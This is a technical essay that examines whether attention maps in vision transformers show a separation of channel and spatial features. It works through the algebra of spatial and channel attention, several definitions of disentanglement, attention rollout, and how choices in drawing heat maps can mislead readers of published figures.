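# Attention maps as evidence that transformers separate channel and spatial features

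## Attention maps, channels and the meaning of disentanglement

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a list of vectors, called tokens, and repeatedly updates them by mixing them with one another, a step called attention. For each token, attention computes one weight for every token in the list and uses these weights to compute the token's update as a weighted average. The matrix of weights is called an attention map. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the architecture for text, and *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) applied it to images, where each token represents a region and researchers can overlay a row of the map on the image as a heat map.

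Papers on vision transformers often print attention maps from several layers. Some conclude from these maps that the network has separated what a feature is from where it is. They usually call the two channel information and spatial information, and describe them as "disentangled". Even if the printed examples are typical, this claim is ambiguous, and most of its possible meanings concern something other than the weights in the map.

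### From an image to a matrix of weights

A vision transformer cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches. An image $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-by-16 patches yields 196. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) explains that transformers use patches instead of single pixels because the computation attention requires grows with the square of the number of tokens. A linear projection then turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of $C$ numbers, the patch token. Many models add one more token, the [CLS] token, whose final vector summarizes the whole image and feeds the classifier. The algebra below omits the [CLS] token.

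Stacking the patch tokens as rows gives a matrix $X$ with $N$ rows and $C$ columns. Each row is the feature vector at one position. A "channel" here is a column of $X$, which holds one coordinate of the feature vectors across all positions.

Attention begins by multiplying $X$ by three matrices that the network learns in training, which gives the queries $Q = XW_q$, the keys $K = XW_k$ and the values $V = XW_v$. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score. Dividing by the square root of the query length $d_k$ keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax function (exponentiate each score in a row, then divide by the row's total) turns them into positive weights that sum to one:

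$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices and its own map $A$. The layer adds the heads' results to $X$ through a residual connection, and the running total that passes from layer to layer is called the residual stream. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately and adds its output to the same total. McCormick (2025) breaks up the usual notation to show that each head independently adds its own result to the stream, and that within a head the query-key part works separately from the value-output part. The attention map comes entirely from the query-key part, so it gives the proportions in which a head mixes information from the tokens but not the information being mixed.

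### One matrix, two maps

The maps so far use spatial attention, in which the tokens are positions and the map is $N$ by $N$. Channel attention treats the columns of the feature matrix as tokens instead, which gives a $C$ by $C$ map. *XCiT* (El-Nouby, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) uses channel attention in a vision transformer, largely to save computation. It computes the scores from $K^\top Q$ rather than $QK^\top$, so the computation grows only linearly with the number of patches. *DaViT* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) alternates spatial and channel attention in one network. Both models split the channels into groups and compute a separate map within each. For instance, XCiT-S12 has 384 channels in 8 heads, so each such layer has eight 48 by 48 maps, whatever the size of the image. These maps don't include relations between channels in different groups.

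A very small case shows what the two maps have in common. Take three patches and two channels, and leave out the learned projections and the scaling, so that queries, keys and values all equal $X$:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad XX^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

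The first row of spatial scores is (1, 1, 0). Softmax turns it into $(e, e, 1)/(2e+1)$, or about (0.42, 0.42, 0.16), so the first patch puts equal weight on itself and the identical second patch, and less on the third. Applying softmax to the channel scores gives the rows (0.88, 0.12) and (0.27, 0.73).

The second channel puts a weight of 0.27 on the first, and the first puts 0.12 on the second, although the score between them is zero in both directions. These weights differ only because channel one is active in two patches and channel two in one, which gives channel one a larger score with itself. El-Nouby and colleagues scale each column of queries and keys to unit length before taking the product, which would remove the asymmetry in this example. Each channel would then put 0.73 on itself, before any adjustment of the softmax's sharpness.

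The two score matrices have different shapes but the same nonzero eigenvalues, 2 and 1; the larger matrix has an extra zero. The nonzero eigenvalues match for any $X$. If $XX^\top v = \lambda v$ with $\lambda$ not zero, multiplying both sides by $X^\top$ gives $X^\top X (X^\top v) = \lambda (X^\top v)$, so $X^\top v$ is an eigenvector of the channel scores with the same eigenvalue. In the example, the pattern "patches one and two together", $v = (1, 1, 0)$, becomes $X^\top v = (2, 0)$, which is channel one. El-Nouby and colleagues use this relation to motivate their design. It also holds with learned projections if both maps use the same queries and keys, because $QK^\top$ and $K^\top Q$ always share their nonzero eigenvalues. The eigenvalues no longer match after softmax (the second is 0.42 for the spatial map and 0.61 for the channel map), and real networks use different weights for the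 two kinds of attention. Even so, a spatial map and a channel map printed side by side may be two summaries of one matrix, so having both is not evidence that the network has separated channel and spatial features.

The literature sometimes overlooks this. *DisentangleFormer* (Liao, Liò and colleagues, 2025), which presents a model for images with many recorded wavelengths, defines a "spatial view" $X$ as containing primarily structural and positional information and a "channel view" $X^\top$ as containing primarily semantic information. But $X$ and $X^\top$ hold exactly the same numbers, so any difference in what the two streams end up containing must come from what the network does to the views afterwards.

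### What shuffling the patches changes

Channel attention does have one property that looks like separation. Reorder the rows of $X$ with a permutation matrix $\Pi$, and the channel scores become

$$(\Pi X)^\top (\Pi X) = X^\top \Pi^\top \Pi X = X^\top X$$

Reordering the patches does not change the channel map, because each of its entries is a sum over all positions and a sum does not depend on order. The rows and columns of the spatial map are reordered in the same way as the patches.

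Learned projections preserve this as long as they act along the channels. With $Q = XW_q$ and $K = XW_k$, the score matrix is $W_k^\top X^\top X W_q$, and the shuffle cancels as before. XCiT and DaViT both work this way. Ding and colleagues keep the projections on the channel side even after transposing because the number of patches varies with image size, and a weight matrix tied to positions would fit only one size.

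DisentangleFormer does the opposite. Its channel path feeds the transposed matrix, $C$ by $N$, into a standard transformer encoder, so the learned matrices multiply the position dimension. The scores take the form $X^\top W_q W_k^\top X$ with weights of size $N$, and the shuffle no longer cancels. If, in the toy example, $W_q$ and $W_k$ both keep the first position and discard the rest, the channel map has rows (0.73, 0.27) and (0.50, 0.50). Swapping the first and third patches changes the rows to (0.50, 0.50) and (0.27, 0.73). The "channel" path can therefore use the arrangement of the patches. This isn't a fault in the design, and it may well help on images where layout matters, but it makes the path hard to describe as free of spatial information.

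Even the invariant version is weaker than it seems. It concerns the rows of $X$ as they enter one layer. Shuffling the squares in the original photograph is a different operation, because the network adds position information to the tokens at the start, and in XCiT small convolutions also mix neighbouring patches after each channel-attention step. The output also retains location information when the weights are invariant, because the layer applies the same channel mixture at every position without moving any of them.

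The spatial map has a matching invariance. If we replace the two channels in the example with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, the spatial scores do not change, but the channel map changes from (0.88, 0.12) and (0.27, 0.73) to (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73). A channel map therefore depends on the choice of coordinate axes in feature space. This will matter below because the most careful definition of "disentangled" does not depend on that choice.

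### Channels are not bands, and spatial is not position

Each input band of an image has a physical meaning, such as a wavelength in a hyperspectral image or a stain in microscopy. A channel, as the term is used here, is a coordinate that the network has learned. Channels match input bands only if nothing mixes the bands before attention, and usually something does. The patch embedding of an ordinary colour image computes each channel value as a weighted sum of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values, so a single channel blends all three colours and can also respond to the arrangement of light and dark inside the patch. The channels therefore contain some spatial information from the first step. Liao and colleagues describe their channel view as treating spectral bands as tokens, but their network passes the input through an embedding layer before the two paths divide. A bright cell in that model's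 channel map relates two learned features, and interpreting it as a relation between two wavelengths would require an additional argument about what the embedding did.

People often confuse the distinction between channel and spatial features with the distinction between content and position. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) splits each token's vector into the sum of three parts: an average over all images and positions, a positional part (the average vector at that position across images, minus the overall average), and a content part (the remainder, which varies with the image). As an invented example, suppose the overall average is (0.5, 0.5) and the top-left token averages (0.2, 0.9). Its positional part is then (−0.3, 0.4). In an image where that token equals (0.3, 0.8), its content part is (0.1, −0.1). Both parts have nonzero values in both channels.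 The channel/spatial distinction is about the axes of the matrix, while the content/position distinction is about sources of variation within each vector, so one cannot substitute for the other.

The matrix in the toy example contains information only about which patches are alike, not where they are, yet it still has a spatial map, which is based entirely on content. Conversely, a channel map can reflect position, because positional parts enter the sum $X^\top X$ along with everything else. According to the 2026 decomposition paper, attention maps show where the weight concentrates but not whether queries and keys match on position, content or both.

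*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* tests how much the model depends on position embeddings, the learned vectors that distinguish tokens at different locations. Removing them lowered the accuracy of a simple classifier, fitted to five labelled examples per class, from about 64.2 to 61.4 per cent. A two-dimensional scheme and a relative one did no better than the plain one-dimensional list. Position information therefore helped, but the network kept most of its accuracy on this task without it.

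The word "position" can also mislead. In the decomposition, it refers to a token's position in the grid. An object's location, such as whether a cat is on the left or right of a photograph, varies with the image and so counts as content. In papers that claim to separate "what" from "where", "where" usually refers to the object's location.

### Four senses of "disentangled"

In the architectural sense, a model disentangles two kinds of information when it processes them along separate computational paths. DisentangleFormer sends the same features through a spatial encoder and a channel encoder in parallel. DaViT applies channel attention to the output of spatial attention, and Liao and colleagues count that as entangled because one result depends on the other. The architecture diagram or the code shows whether the paths are separate, and an attention map adds no evidence. However, the diagram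 cannot establish that the two outputs differ in content. Both are functions of the same $X$, and if each path preserved everything in $X$, each output would completely determine the other. The paths are also separate only within a block. The block joins the two outputs, projects them and adds the result to its input, so from the second block onwards both paths start from a mixture.

The claim that heads specialise is different because it concerns what training produced, namely that some heads match tokens by content, others by position, and that this division is stable. El-Nouby and colleagues print maps in which each head covers a coherent part of the image, and such figures are a reasonable source of hypotheses. Supporting the claim requires a number for every head, computed over many images (the decomposition paper uses 5,000), and some estimate of how much heads would differ anyway.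 The alternative is that each head contributes only a partial signal, in which case a head-by-head analysis may be incomplete even if done well. Even if heads do specialise, they all add to the same stream, so the resulting representation can still be thoroughly mixed.

The third sense is statistical independence, which means that over some collection of images, knowing one set of features gives no information about the other. Evidence for it must concern the joint distribution of the features. Low correlation doesn't establish independence. For example, a variable that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often has zero correlation with its square, even though it determines the square exactly.

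Independence has a deeper limitation, which is that it does not identify the factors that generated the data. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) is the standard reference for this result. It considers independent factors $z$ (the paper's example is the content and position of objects) that generate an image $x$, and a method that has to recover the factors from images alone. Its theorem states that for two or more factors with independent distributions, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while every component of $f(z)$ depends on every component of $z$. For example, if two independent standard Gaussian variables are rotated by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are also independent standard Gaussians, but each mixes both originals.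 Since the images look the same under either description, a method that has only images cannot determine which is true, and a representation that is disentangled with respect to $z$ is entangled with respect to $f(z)$.

Disentanglement is possible with an inductive bias, an assumption built into the model or the data that favours some solutions over others. Locatello and colleagues conclude that the model needs a bias towards particular solutions, and that the data must have the structure that makes those solutions the right ones. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and reconstructs the image from it. Random seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they could not identify the good models without ground-truth labels.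 These networks output a distribution for each image. An underappreciated side result is that most of the methods decorrelated samples from this distribution, but the components of its mean, the vector that people actually use as the representation, remained correlated.

The theorem concerns unsupervised learning with independent factors, so it does not strictly apply to a transformer trained on class labels. It is still a caution against inferring from good performance and independent-looking streams that a network must have found the real "what" and "where". Splitting the computation by rows and columns is itself an inductive bias, and whether it suits a given set of images is an empirical question.

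Statistical independence can also be too strict a requirement for disentanglement. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of 3D-printed objects where certain shapes come only in certain colours. Shape and colour are then statistically dependent, although either could change without affecting the other. Content and position are often dependent in photographs, where sky tends to be at the top, and a representation that captured both accurately would show this dependence. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) goes further by defining factors by how they act on the observed data, regardless of how the factors are distributed. Its simplest criterion requires different factors to control different pixels. This works for two objects side by side, but not for the colour and location of a single object, because both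 change the pixels along its outline. Some of the paper's weaker criteria allow such overlap.

The remaining sense of disentanglement is independent response to intervention, meaning that changing one factor while holding the others fixed should change only the matching part of the representation. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) formalises this using the example of a grid world with one object that can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour. Each family of changes is a group of transformations. A representation is disentangled if changes in the world correspond to changes in the representation, and if the representation decomposes into subspaces such that each family acts on its own subspace and leaves the others unchanged. These subspaces may have several dimensions and need not line up with the coordinate axes. A channel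 map depends on the choice of axes, so reading it cell by cell can miss a separation that exists.

Under this definition, whether a model is disentangled depends on how the transformations are divided into families. A model with one subspace for colour and one for position is disentangled if the chosen families are colour and position, but entangled if horizontal and vertical position are separate families and the model does not separate them. No representation can give rotations of an object about each of three axes their own subspace, because these rotations affect one another. An author who claims that a transformer separates what is in an image from where it is should therefore list the transformations they mean.

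The evidence is an experiment with controlled images, in which Suter and colleagues fix the factor that a set of features should capture, vary a nuisance factor, and measure how far the average features shift. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) explains that the top score, 1.0, means that a feature changes when its own factor changes and does not change under any other intervention. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents the ideal outcome as a table of which learned feature depends on which true factor, with a single entry in every row and column. These tests require known factors, which are available for synthetic scenes but mostly not for photographs. The effort can be useful in practice, since *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) reports a strong correlation between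 the accuracy a model loses under interventions and the dependence between its features on the interventional data.

The matrix $X$ as a whole is not disentangled under the linear version of the definition, even though it has separate axes for position and channel. For example, a blank image might contain one object, whose token is (1, 0) if the object is red and (0, 1) if it is blue, with zeros at all other positions. Moving the object shifts its entry to another row, and recolouring it shifts the entry to another column. Every entry lies in both a row and a column, so the same numbers respond to both changes. However, the average over positions changes only with colour, and the sum over channels changes only with movement. A what/where claim can therefore be true of these summaries but false of the features that a layer passes on, so anyone making such a claim has to specify which vectors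 they mean.

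## How to produce attention maps at different layers

ViT-Base, a widely used vision transformer, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a single photograph gives 144 spatial attention maps. Each map has 197 rows, one for each of the 196 patches and one for the [CLS] token. Any row can be drawn as a heat map, which makes 28,368 possible heat maps per photograph. *Rethinking Semantic Segmentation from a Sequence-to-Sequence Perspective with Transformers* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses a model with 24 layers of 16 heads, which gives 384 maps. A printed figure has room for only a few images, so its author has to select or summarise, and either step can create or remove a pattern.

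### Layer, head and query token

Papers do not all number layers the same way. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) numbers blocks from the output, so its "block 1" is the last layer. Comparing architectures also requires choosing which layers to match. Ding and colleagues divide a plain 12-layer transformer into groups of 2, 2, 6 and 2 layers to compare it with the four stages of DaViT, and a different grouping would change which layers are compared.

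The layer also determines what a token represents. In the first layer, the top-left token represents the top-left patch. By layer 9, it also contains information from many other tokens, so a bright square there means that the query attended to the vector at that position, which may contain little information about the patch's pixels.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much this matters in a six-layer language model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared the changes with the [CLS] token's attention weights. The rank correlation averaged 0.69 in layer 1, about −0.1 in layers 3 and 4, and 0.29 in layer 6. Above layer 3 the weights were almost uniform, probably because the tokens carried similar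 information by then. A flat map from a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the whole input equally.

Some features of an attention map come from the architecture. DaViT computes spatial attention inside local windows, so a token cannot put weight outside its own window, and the map is dark there whatever the model has learned.

If an author looks through 144 heads' maps and prints the one that best outlines a dog, the figure shows little more than that such a head exists for that photograph. *Surface Vision Transformers* (Dahan, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which predicts intelligence scores from brain surfaces, avoids this selection problem. Its smaller model has only three heads per layer, and the paper prints a map for each.

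An attention map shows one query token's row of attention weights. For a classifier, the query is usually [CLS], because the classifier uses only that token's final vector. Segmentation models label every pixel and need no such summary, so Zheng and colleagues pick points in the image and show the map for each. A query on a car will often highlight the rest of the car simply because its patches have similar features. If all the chosen points lie on objects, the maps may exaggerate how object-centred the model is.

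A column of the map shows how much weight one token receives from every token, including itself, whereas a row shows how much it gives to each. If two tokens have rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the first column is (0.9, 0.5), so the first token receives 1.4 of the 2.0 units of weight available, even though the second token divides its attention evenly. Captions that say "attention to the object" often don't make clear whether the picture shows a row or a column.

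### Averages and maxima over heads

Most figures combine the heads of a layer, usually by averaging. If one head has weights (1, 0) over two patches and another has (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5). Two heads that both have weights (0.5, 0.5) give the same average, although the first pair is completely specialised and the second is not specialised at all. A head-averaged map therefore can neither support nor refute a claim about specialisation.

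Taking the maximum instead gives (1, 1) for the specialised pair and (0.5, 0.5) for the other. This keeps the difference, unless the plotting code then divides each map by its largest value, which makes both (1, 1). The maximum is also biased, because adding more maps to the pool can raise it but never lower it.

Luka, Negrel and Picard (2023), in *Image Compression using only Attention based Neural Networks*, use both the mean and the maximum of attention on one model. The model compresses an image of 256 patches into 64 vectors, called image queries, which collect information from the patches through 12 layers of 12 heads. The maximum over all queries, layers and heads is nearly uniform across the image, which they take to mean that at least one query attends to each area at least once, as a compression model needs. The mean over layers and heads for query 11 is concentrated on part of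 a roof. They interpret the mean as showing where a query attends most, and the maximum as showing whether any query attends to a region at all.

The two pictures also differ in how many queries they pool. Each patch in the first picture shows the largest of 64 × 12 × 12 = 9,216 weights, so a single high weight anywhere in the network can make it bright. To check the heat map for query 11, Luka and colleagues reconstructed the image without that query. The region it had attended to came out wrong, although the model filled it with plausible roof texture. The query's maximum maps also showed that it attended to different places in different crops of one photograph, which the mean had hidden.

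### Combining layers with attention rollout

Averaging across layers has the same drawback as averaging across heads, and it also ignores the order of the layers. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, follows the weights back to the input instead. Let $A_l$ be the head-averaged attention map of layer $l$. The residual connection adds each token's old vector to its update, and rollout represents this by adding the identity matrix $I$ and halving, so that each row still sums to one:

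$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}A_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R_1 = \hat{A}_1, \qquad R_l = \hat{A}_l R_{l-1}$$

Row $i$ of $R_l$ estimates how much of each input token has reached token $i$ by layer $l$. For an example with two tokens, let layer 1 have rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), and layer 2 have rows (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). Then

$$\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \hat{A}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.60 & 0.40 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \quad R_2 = \hat{A}_2\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.67 & 0.33 \\ 0.425 & 0.575 \end{pmatrix}$$

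The last-layer map for token 1 is (0.2, 0.8), which suggests that token 1 depends mostly on token 2. Its rollout is (0.67, 0.33), which suggests that it depends mostly on itself. Token 1 keeping its own content through both layers contributes 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 of the 0.67. The remaining 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 comes from content that moved from token 1 to token 2 in the first layer and back in the second. Either correction is enough to reverse the order. Adding the identity to the last layer alone gives (0.60, 0.40), and multiplying the two maps without any identity gives (0.58, 0.42).

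Multiplying the layers in the wrong order gives about (0.58, 0.42). This mistake is easy to make if you miss that Chefer and colleagues count layers from the output in their formula. They also leave out the halving. This doesn't change the pattern within a map, but it doubles the total with every layer, so maps from different depths can't be compared on one colour scale.

Rollout makes strong assumptions. It weights the old vector and the update equally by convention, without measuring the split for each model. If the old vector should get nine tenths of the weight, token 1's rollout in the example would be (0.91, 0.09). Rollout also treats every layer as a linear mixture of tokens. It ignores the value vectors, so a token with a high attention weight counts heavily even if the vector it passes on is close to zero. It also ignores the feed-forward layers, which can amplify or suppress the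 information that attention adds.

Chefer and colleagues add that rollout cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. The rollout map also doesn't depend on the class, so a photograph of a dog and a cat gives the same map for "dog" as for "cat". For a chosen class, their method replaces each attention weight in each layer with the product of its relevance score and the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. It keeps only the positive products, averages them over heads, adds the identity matrix, and multiplies the results across layers as rollout does. The final map shows estimated support for the class rather than attention weights.

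Even with these simplifications, rollout can improve on raw attention weights. In the verb experiment, its correlation with the effect of blanking out words was 0.71 at the last layer, compared with 0.29 for the raw weights. But on a larger language model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, the correlation with input gradients (how sensitive the output is to each word) was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention, so rollout does not guarantee a good explanation.

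To avoid averaging, some authors, including Dahan and colleagues, roll out each head separately, multiplying head 1 of every layer together, then head 2, and so on. Abnar and Zuidema warn that this method wrongly assumes heads do not exchange information between layers. The numbering is also arbitrary, so swapping heads 1 and 2 in one layer, along with their learned matrices, changes the "head 1" rollout but not the network's output. Abnar and Zuidema instead multiply one head's attention matrix in the layer of interest by the head-averaged rollout of the layers below.

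### From a row of numbers to a heat map

To draw the [CLS] row, Chefer and colleagues drop the entry for [CLS], arrange the remaining values in the patch grid, and enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in pixels with weighted averages of neighbouring values. Dropping the [CLS] entry can hide how much weight the patches receive in total. If [CLS] puts 0.6 of its weight on itself, the patches receive only 0.4, but after the values are rescaled, the picture looks the same as if the patches had received all of it.

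Rescaling to a range of 0 to 1 causes a similar problem. With 196 patches, even attention gives each patch a weight of about 0.0051. A head whose weights run from 0.0050 to 0.0052 spreads its attention almost evenly, but stretching those weights across the full colour range makes it look as selective as a head that puts half its weight on one patch. Rescaling each panel separately can therefore make all the layers look equally focused, or make attention seem to shift between layers when the weights have barely changed. Using the same range for every panel avoids this, although layers with nearly even attention may then look blank.

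Thresholding removes still more information. Dahan and colleagues normalise each head's map to a 0-to-1 range and hide everything below 0.5, so a region at 0.49 disappears while one at 0.51 stays. This makes the map easier to read on a folded brain surface, but the cutoff creates the sharp borders.

Enlarging the map adds no information. A 14 by 14 grid on a 224 by 224 photograph has one value for every 256 pixels, and the smooth contours between those values come from interpolation. If neighbouring patches have weights 0.2 and 0.8, the enlarged map shows 0.5 at their border, a weight that neither patch has. Overlaying the map on the photograph makes it more persuasive, because the photograph supplies the fine edges that the map lacks. In models such as DaViT, the grid for an image of this size shrinks from 56 by 56 in the first stage to 7 by 7 in the last, so late maps will look smoother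 and more blob-like regardless of what the model has learned.

The last step is choosing a colour scale. A linear scale shows a few strong patches against a dark background, while a logarithmic scale also makes weak weights visible, though they may hardly matter. Colour maps with abrupt changes of hue can make a gradual change look like a boundary. Showing the raw grid once, with square cells and a labelled colour bar, is an easy way to check for these effects.

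### Why channel maps need a different picture

A channel attention map cannot be overlaid on the input image, because its rows and columns are channels rather than positions. An author can print the matrix itself, but knowing that channel 17 attends to channel 4 means little unless the reader also knows what the two channels respond to. In *Dual Attention Network for Scene Segmentation*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2018) found the channel map hard to visualise directly, so they showed two of the output channels, the 4th and the 11th, as images instead.

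Each channel has one value per position, so its column of the feature matrix can be arranged as a grid. In the three-patch example from the previous section, channel one is (1, 1, 0) and channel two is (0, 0, 1). Channel two's attention row was (0.27, 0.73), so its output is 0.27 × (1, 1, 0) + 0.73 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.27, 0.27, 0.73). All three lists can be drawn as heat maps, but these maps show activations, the strength of a feature at each position. The attention weights only set the proportions in which the channels were mixed. The weights 0.27 and 0.73 reappear in the output because the input channels here contain only zeros and ones. With ordinary feature values, the output heat map would not show the weights.

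Ding and colleagues show more of the process. For the third stage of DaViT, they print an output channel next to the seven input channels with the highest weights for it, in order of weight. DaViT computes channel attention in groups of 32, so these are the top seven of 32 candidates. The figure omits the weights, so readers can't tell whether the top channel had a weight of 0.60 or 0.04, which is close to the roughly 0.03 each channel would get from an even split.

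It also has no low-weight channels for comparison, so readers cannot tell whether the selected channels look different from the rest. *Differentiating Features for Scene Segmentation Based on Dedicated Attention Mechanisms* (2019) includes a figure that shows a low-weight channel (51) beside two high-weight channels (11 and 126), in which cars, trees and road are recognisable. One low-weight channel out of 128 is a weak control, but printing several at random would take little effort.

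In a separate figure, Ding and colleagues show one randomly chosen channel at each of four stages. Choosing at random prevents cherry-picking, but readers cannot follow a feature through the network because a channel in stage 1 has no counterpart in stage 4. Stage 4 has eight times as many channels as stage 1 in all the DaViT models.

### Filtered and accumulated maps

Two methods from 2025 process attention maps further to make them clearer. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) argue that averaging heads blurs useful signals, and propose a statistical filter. They roll out each head separately and compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the resulting values. They then set entries of at least $\mu + K\sigma$ to 1 and all others to 0, where the user chooses $K$. The final map is the sum of the heads' filtered maps, each multiplied by the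 largest value in that head's rollout.

A patch is bright in this picture if it stands out within several heads, or within a head that has a high maximum. Because the threshold adapts to each head, a nearly flat map can end up looking sharply peaked. With $K = 1$, the values (0.24, 0.24, 0.24, 0.28) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) both become (0, 0, 0, 1). The head weights, 0.28 and 0.7, restore part of the difference.

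Ayyar and colleagues also offer a class-specific version that multiplies the attention weights by their gradients before the rollout. One of their published equations adds the identity matrix to account for the residual connections, but the next multiplies the original maps without it, so anyone reproducing the method has to check the code.

The Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map of Liao, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer*, brings in the value vectors that rollout ignores. In each block, attention updates the [CLS] token with a weighted sum of value vectors. The method keeps the terms of this sum apart, so each patch retains its own contribution. It then multiplies every channel by an importance coefficient, which measures how much the score of a chosen class would rise if that channel of the update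 increased, with negative coefficients set to zero. Adding over channels gives one number per patch:

$$L_p = \sum_d \max(c_d, 0)\, a_p V_{pd}$$

Here $a_p$ is the weight that [CLS] puts on patch $p$, $V_{pd}$ is channel $d$ of that patch's value vector, and $c_d$ is that channel's coefficient. Suppose two patches have weights 0.8 and 0.2 and value vectors (0.1, 1) and (2, 0). For a class that depends only on the first channel, the patches score 0.08 and 0.40, so the patch with less attention contributes more. For a class that depends only on the second channel, they score 0.80 and 0.

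The map for a given depth is the sum of the block maps up to that point. Consecutive panels therefore share most of their content, and some of the smooth change from panel to panel would appear even if the individual blocks had little in common. Plotting each block's own map as well would show what that block added. As printed, the formula for an intermediate block sums over all the blocks, which would make every panel identical.

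An accumulated map estimates which token positions have supplied the [CLS] token with evidence for a class so far. It uses one coefficient per channel, but these coefficients are not channel attention because none of them relates two channels to each other. The map also multiplies spatial weights by channel quantities and sums over the channels, so it cannot show whether the model separates spatial and channel information.

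### What to put in the caption

Zheng and colleagues caption one figure only as examples of attention maps from their model trained on a named data set. They mention a recursive method similar to rollout in their appendix, but they don't explain how they treated the heads or give the colour range in either place. There are 384 maps per image, so a reader could not reproduce the figure from that description.

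A reproducible caption names the trained model and input size, the layer and the direction of counting, the query token, and the head or the rule for combining heads. If the map combines layers, the caption gives the formula, including the weight on the identity. It states what happened to the [CLS] entry, how the author rescaled and enlarged the map, any threshold, and whether the panels share a colour range. It also explains how the author chose the images. All this fits in a few lines:

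The maps come from layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 of ViT-Base, counted from the input, for the first eight images of the validation set at an input size of 224 × 224. Each panel shows the [CLS] row of one layer's attention map, averaged over the 12 heads, with the [CLS] entry removed and the remaining weights not rescaled. The weights are plotted on a 14 × 14 grid without interpolation, and all panels share a linear colour scale from 0 to 0.03.

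For channel attention, the caption should also identify the output channel and its group and indicate whether the pictures show features before or after attention. Each channel's weight should appear beside it.

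## What published attention figures show about separation

An attention figure is evidence of separation only if it would look different for a network that had mixed its features. Papers rarely print that comparison, but some include parts of it, and for the others readers can often work out what a mixed or untrained network would have produced. The answer depends on what the figure plots, which may be a spatial map of one image, a pattern pooled over many images, pictures of single channels, or a map beside a table of similarities.

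### Maps that follow objects

The most familiar figure overlays one spatial map on one photograph, with a comment that the bright region has the shape of an object. An untrained network can produce such a picture too. *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) shows the maps of an attention layer with random weights and notes that the shapes in the image are easy to make out. The paper includes these maps for contrast with layers that attend purely by position, whose maps show no shapes, but they also work as a control for every object-shaped map.

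The reason is simple algebra. Write $M = W_q W_k^\top$, so that the score of patch $j$ for query patch $i$ is $x_i M x_j^\top$ before scaling. In the three-patch example from the first section, the first two patches have the token (1, 0) and the third has (0, 1). For any matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}$$

the first patch's scores are $(a, a, b)$. The two identical patches get the same weight whatever the four numbers are, and the third almost always gets a different one. The patches of a clear sky are nearly identical, so they come out in nearly the same colour, and the edge of the sky becomes visible. Position embeddings blur this a little, because identical patches in different places then have different tokens.

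Training can change which region of an attention map is bright. If a trained head is bright on the dog in most dog photographs, while untrained heads are bright on the dog in some and on the grass in others, the network has learned something about dogs. A single overlay can't show this difference, because seeing it requires comparing trained and untrained heads across many photographs.

*See the Future, Classify the Present* (Ahmad, Vivone and colleagues, 2026) overlays "attention responses" on the correct land-cover maps for five hyperspectral scenes and places the overlays beside maps of the model's errors. The model assigns a type of land cover to each pixel. One transformer takes wavelength bands as tokens, a second takes pixels, and a third combines the two. A further module, the latent rollout, generates several hypothetical versions of the combined representation before the final classification.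 Ahmad, Vivone and colleagues report that high attention falls in homogeneous regions, that most errors lie near class boundaries, and that strongly attended regions are mostly classified correctly. They take this as a sign that the rollout directs the model towards informative structures.

The discussion leaves out the layer, head and query, and which of the three transformers produced the responses. The smooth, field-shaped regions also have more ordinary explanations. The model classifies each pixel from a 25 by 25 window, and the windows of two adjacent pixels share 600 of their 625 pixels, so almost anything computed from them will change slowly across the image. One term in the training objective also penalises different predictions for neighbouring pixels. And a field of one crop has similar spectra throughout, which makes its tokens similar for the reason given above.

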